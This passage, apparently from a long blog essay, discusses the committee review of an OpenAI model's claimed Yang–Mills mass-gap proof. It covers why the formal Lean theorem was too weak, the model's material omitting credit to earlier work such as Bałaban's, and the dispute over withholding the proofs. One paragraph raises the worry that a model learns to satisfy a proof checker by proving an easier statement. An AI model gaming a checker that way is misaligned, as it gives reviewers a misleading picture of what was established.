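When the constant is small, correlations fade within a few steps of the grid. At a distance R they shrink roughly like e^(−R/a), where a is the grid spacing. If R is 1,000 steps, this factor is about 10^(−434), and for the same distance on a finer grid it is even smaller. In the limit of zero spacing, different points are uncorrelated and the theory contains no particles.

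This case is much easier, and people had already formalised part of it. *lgt*, a Lean library for gauge theory on a grid, has contained complete proofs of a Yang–Mills mass gap since May 2026. The proofs assume nothing beyond Lean's own axioms, but they apply only to strong interactions on a fixed grid, as the library's documentation makes clear. Someone who saw only the theorem's name, `ym_mass_gap_exponential_decay`, could easily think it solved the hard half of the Clay problem.

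The last row of the table goes wrong in the opposite way. The interaction is so weak on the fine grid that it never becomes noticeable. At a fixed distance r, the formula for asymptotic freedom gives

1/g² = 0.139 · (ln(1/(aΛ)) + ln(1/(rΛ))).

The first logarithm grows without limit as a shrinks, so g tends to zero. What remains is eight independent copies of free electromagnetism.

A theorem stating only that Wilson's lattice theories have a continuum limit that satisfies the axioms would therefore be too weak, because it could be true of any of these limits. OpenAI's theorem was probably stronger, since the committee described the shortfall as slight. But the example shows how a correct proof about Yang–Mills theory on a grid can fail to establish the result for Yang–Mills theory in the continuum.

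### What a stronger test has to detect

Jaffe and Witten anticipated this problem when they required the theory's short-distance behaviour to agree with perturbation theory. That requirement rules out both wrong limits and can also distinguish Yang–Mills theory from closely related theories. The table shows how much 1/g² should increase, to lowest order, each time the distance shrinks tenfold.

| Theory | Increase in 1/g² |
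|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory with SU(3) | 0.321 |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory with SU(2) | 0.214 |
| QCD with six light quarks | 0.204 |

A free theory has no interaction to measure, so it fails immediately. The values for SU(2) and QCD are close, but SU(2) has three kinds of gluon and QCD has eight, which changes other correlations by a large factor.

Turning such a requirement into a formal theorem takes care because g is not directly observable. One has to state the requirement in terms of quantities that the theory defines, such as correlations of the squared field strength at several points, and prove that their leading corrections have the predicted size. The choices made in formalizing the requirement are matters of physics, which Lean can't check.

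Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a 12 November post on a blog about Lean, advises readers to test any AI-written Lean code before relying on it. A common worry is that a model will learn to satisfy the checker instead of solving the problem, for instance by choosing an easier statement to prove. The Yang–Mills case is reassuring because a construction designed only to satisfy the weak theorem would probably have failed the committee's tests.

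The episode also bears out a post on the blog 4gravitons from 6 November, before the committee had reported. The blog's author had always thought of the existence of Yang–Mills theory as partly a social problem, since one expert might consider it solved while another found the same solution unsatisfactory. The post said that OpenAI's result would probably hold up but might contain a loophole nobody had considered. The theorem did contain a loophole, but the construction survived.

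### The missing credit

The committee also found that OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. In its statement of 25 November, the committee did not say whose work it meant or report any reply from OpenAI. Bałaban is the most obvious candidate, because the construction follows the method he spent much of the 1980s developing. Other mathematicians supplied parts of the wider theory, such as the proof that Wilson's action satisfies reflection positivity, but it is unclear whether the committee had them in mind.

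Citations make a proof of this length easier to check, because a reader who knows that a step comes from a particular paper can compare the two and concentrate on the new parts. Without references, the reader has to work through every step as if it were new. Missing citations also make it harder to judge what the model achieved, since finishing a programme that a human expert had taken most of the way is a different achievement from inventing the whole approach, though both may be impressive.

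Lean can't detect missing credit, because a formal proof needs no references. Its kernel will accept a proof that uses a method from a 1988 paper without naming the author. Someone who knows the literature has to supply the credit, and Jaffe was unusually well placed to notice what was missing.

### The demand for immediate release

The most prominent objection to withholding the proofs came from AGMAI, the mathematicians' group that had already asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Witten's group wanted the proofs released, while Jaffe, who wrote the Clay problem's official description with him, was on the committee that held them.

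AGMAI also began with an approach from OpenAI, which asked some of the group's eventual members about setting up an external advisory board. They formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stressed that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. Unlike the physics committee, they only give advice and leave decisions about release to the companies.

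Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI requested the immediate release of the withheld proofs. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the request on Mastodon at 06:22 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of 26 October in California. AGMAI expressed respect for the physicists but argued that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". It added that OpenAI had justified the earlier delay by the need to wait for the Lean formalisation. Since this was now complete, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

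Mathematicians had discussed this kind of situation in September. After OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, AGMAI asked what AI companies should do and received more than 600 replies, according to its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A "clear plurality" supported the group's recommendations. This is some evidence of what mathematicians wanted, but a plurality may be less than half, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey.

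The committee's check undermines one part of AGMAI's argument. A complete Lean proof was not enough to show that OpenAI had done what it announced, so a scientific question remained. On 27 October nobody outside OpenAI and the committee could have known that the formal theorem was too weak, but the risk was predictable in a subject where even the definition of a theory is controversial.

AGMAI's argument for equal access holds up better. The flaw was in the theorem's statement, which any expert could have examined if the file had been public. Szeider checked the formal statement of the ETH result within a day of its release. The Yang–Mills statement is much harder to judge, and the small number of people qualified to judge it is a reason to give all of them access.

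Withholding the files also hindered people working on the same problem. 4gravitons reports that Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had been using AI to work on Yang–Mills theory. They posted their unfinished work online. By OpenAI's timeline, its model had finished first, but while the proof was private, they couldn't compare the two approaches or see which parts of their own work were still new. The committee later offered to review other people's work on the problem and received several submissions.

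### The committee's reasons for waiting

On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues acknowledged that there were good arguments on both sides and defended their decision as a judgment call. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not just OpenAI. After the check, they were more convinced that material like this should come with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They also thought the failure to credit earlier work was a reason to hold the material back briefly.

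The weak theorem supports the first of these points, because readers of an unexplained Lean file could easily have assumed that the computer had verified the full claim. But OpenAI had already made that claim in public. The committee could have prevented most of the misunderstanding by releasing the material with a warning that nobody had assessed it yet, as it did with the remaining files a month later.

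The committee compared its delay to that of arXiv, the site where physicists and mathematicians post most new papers, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days. But the moderators mostly decide whether a paper belongs on the site, and don't normally check whether its main theorem is the one described in its title. The committee recognised that its own questions were harder and needed more time. A paper held by arXiv is also usually unknown to the public, whereas OpenAI's claim had made headlines around the world.

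Concern about credit is a reason both to withhold a proof and to release it. Releasing a proof with missing citations can harm the people it leaves out, because others start to attribute their ideas to OpenAI's model. This had already happened to some extent to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa during the Navier–Stokes dispute. But the people most likely to notice a missing citation are those whose work was left out, and they couldn't see the proof. Publishing the files with a warning about credit would have let them help.

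On 6 November, 4gravitons suggested a compromise in which the Lean proof would be released and the prose held back. 4gravitons had some sympathy for holding back the prose because OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers had been poorly written. The committee already planned to release the Lean proof before the prose, but only after checking it. Publishing just the formal statement and its definitions, without the proof, would have been an even smaller step. Everyone could then have seen exactly what OpenAI claimed, which was the part that most needed outside scrutiny.

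AGMAI was wrong to think that a finished Lean proof left no scientific reason to wait, but right that the remaining work did not have to be done in private. The committee's check was valuable because of what its members knew, and none of their findings depended on the files being withheld from others.

### Who should set the rules

The committee still recommended holding such material for "a short, fixed period" when a company leaves publication to an outside group. But it concluded that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and that physicists needed an open discussion first, preferably organised by a professional society. Until then, it would not delay any release.

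A fixed period would have been better than what the committee did. On 3 November it hoped to release the Lean proof within about a week but set no deadline for the rest. A limit of three weeks from the announcement would have left enough time to assess pure Yang–Mills theory and forced the release of the QCD material by 16 November, nine days before its actual release.

There are good reasons to include mathematicians as well as physicists in the discussion. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is also a mathematics problem, for which a mathematics institute offers a prize, and AGMAI had already consulted hundreds of mathematicians. If each field set its own policy, a company could take a result that involves both fields to whichever group had the more convenient rules. A body that covers both, such as the International Association of Mathematical Physics, would be a sensible host.

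The committee's policy would also have to cover people who don't hand over control of their work. Douglas and colleagues noted that others who sent them submissions are free to publish at any time. A hold therefore requires the author's agreement. They offered to review such submissions when they could, but didn't promise to look at all of them.

### The material that nobody has assessed

The committee's confirmation applies only to pure Yang–Mills theory. The QCD and grand unified material was withheld for a month, which by early December had led to a list of known problems but no verdict on whether the proofs are correct.

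The list may contain anything from missing references to a serious gap. The case of pure Yang–Mills theory is mildly encouraging, because the construction turned out to be better than the theorem about it. But that result had a Lean proof, so the committee could concentrate on what the theorem meant. If the QCD proof exists only in prose, checking it will take much longer. It will also require new tests, because those for pure Yang–Mills theory can't show that a theory contains the right quarks.
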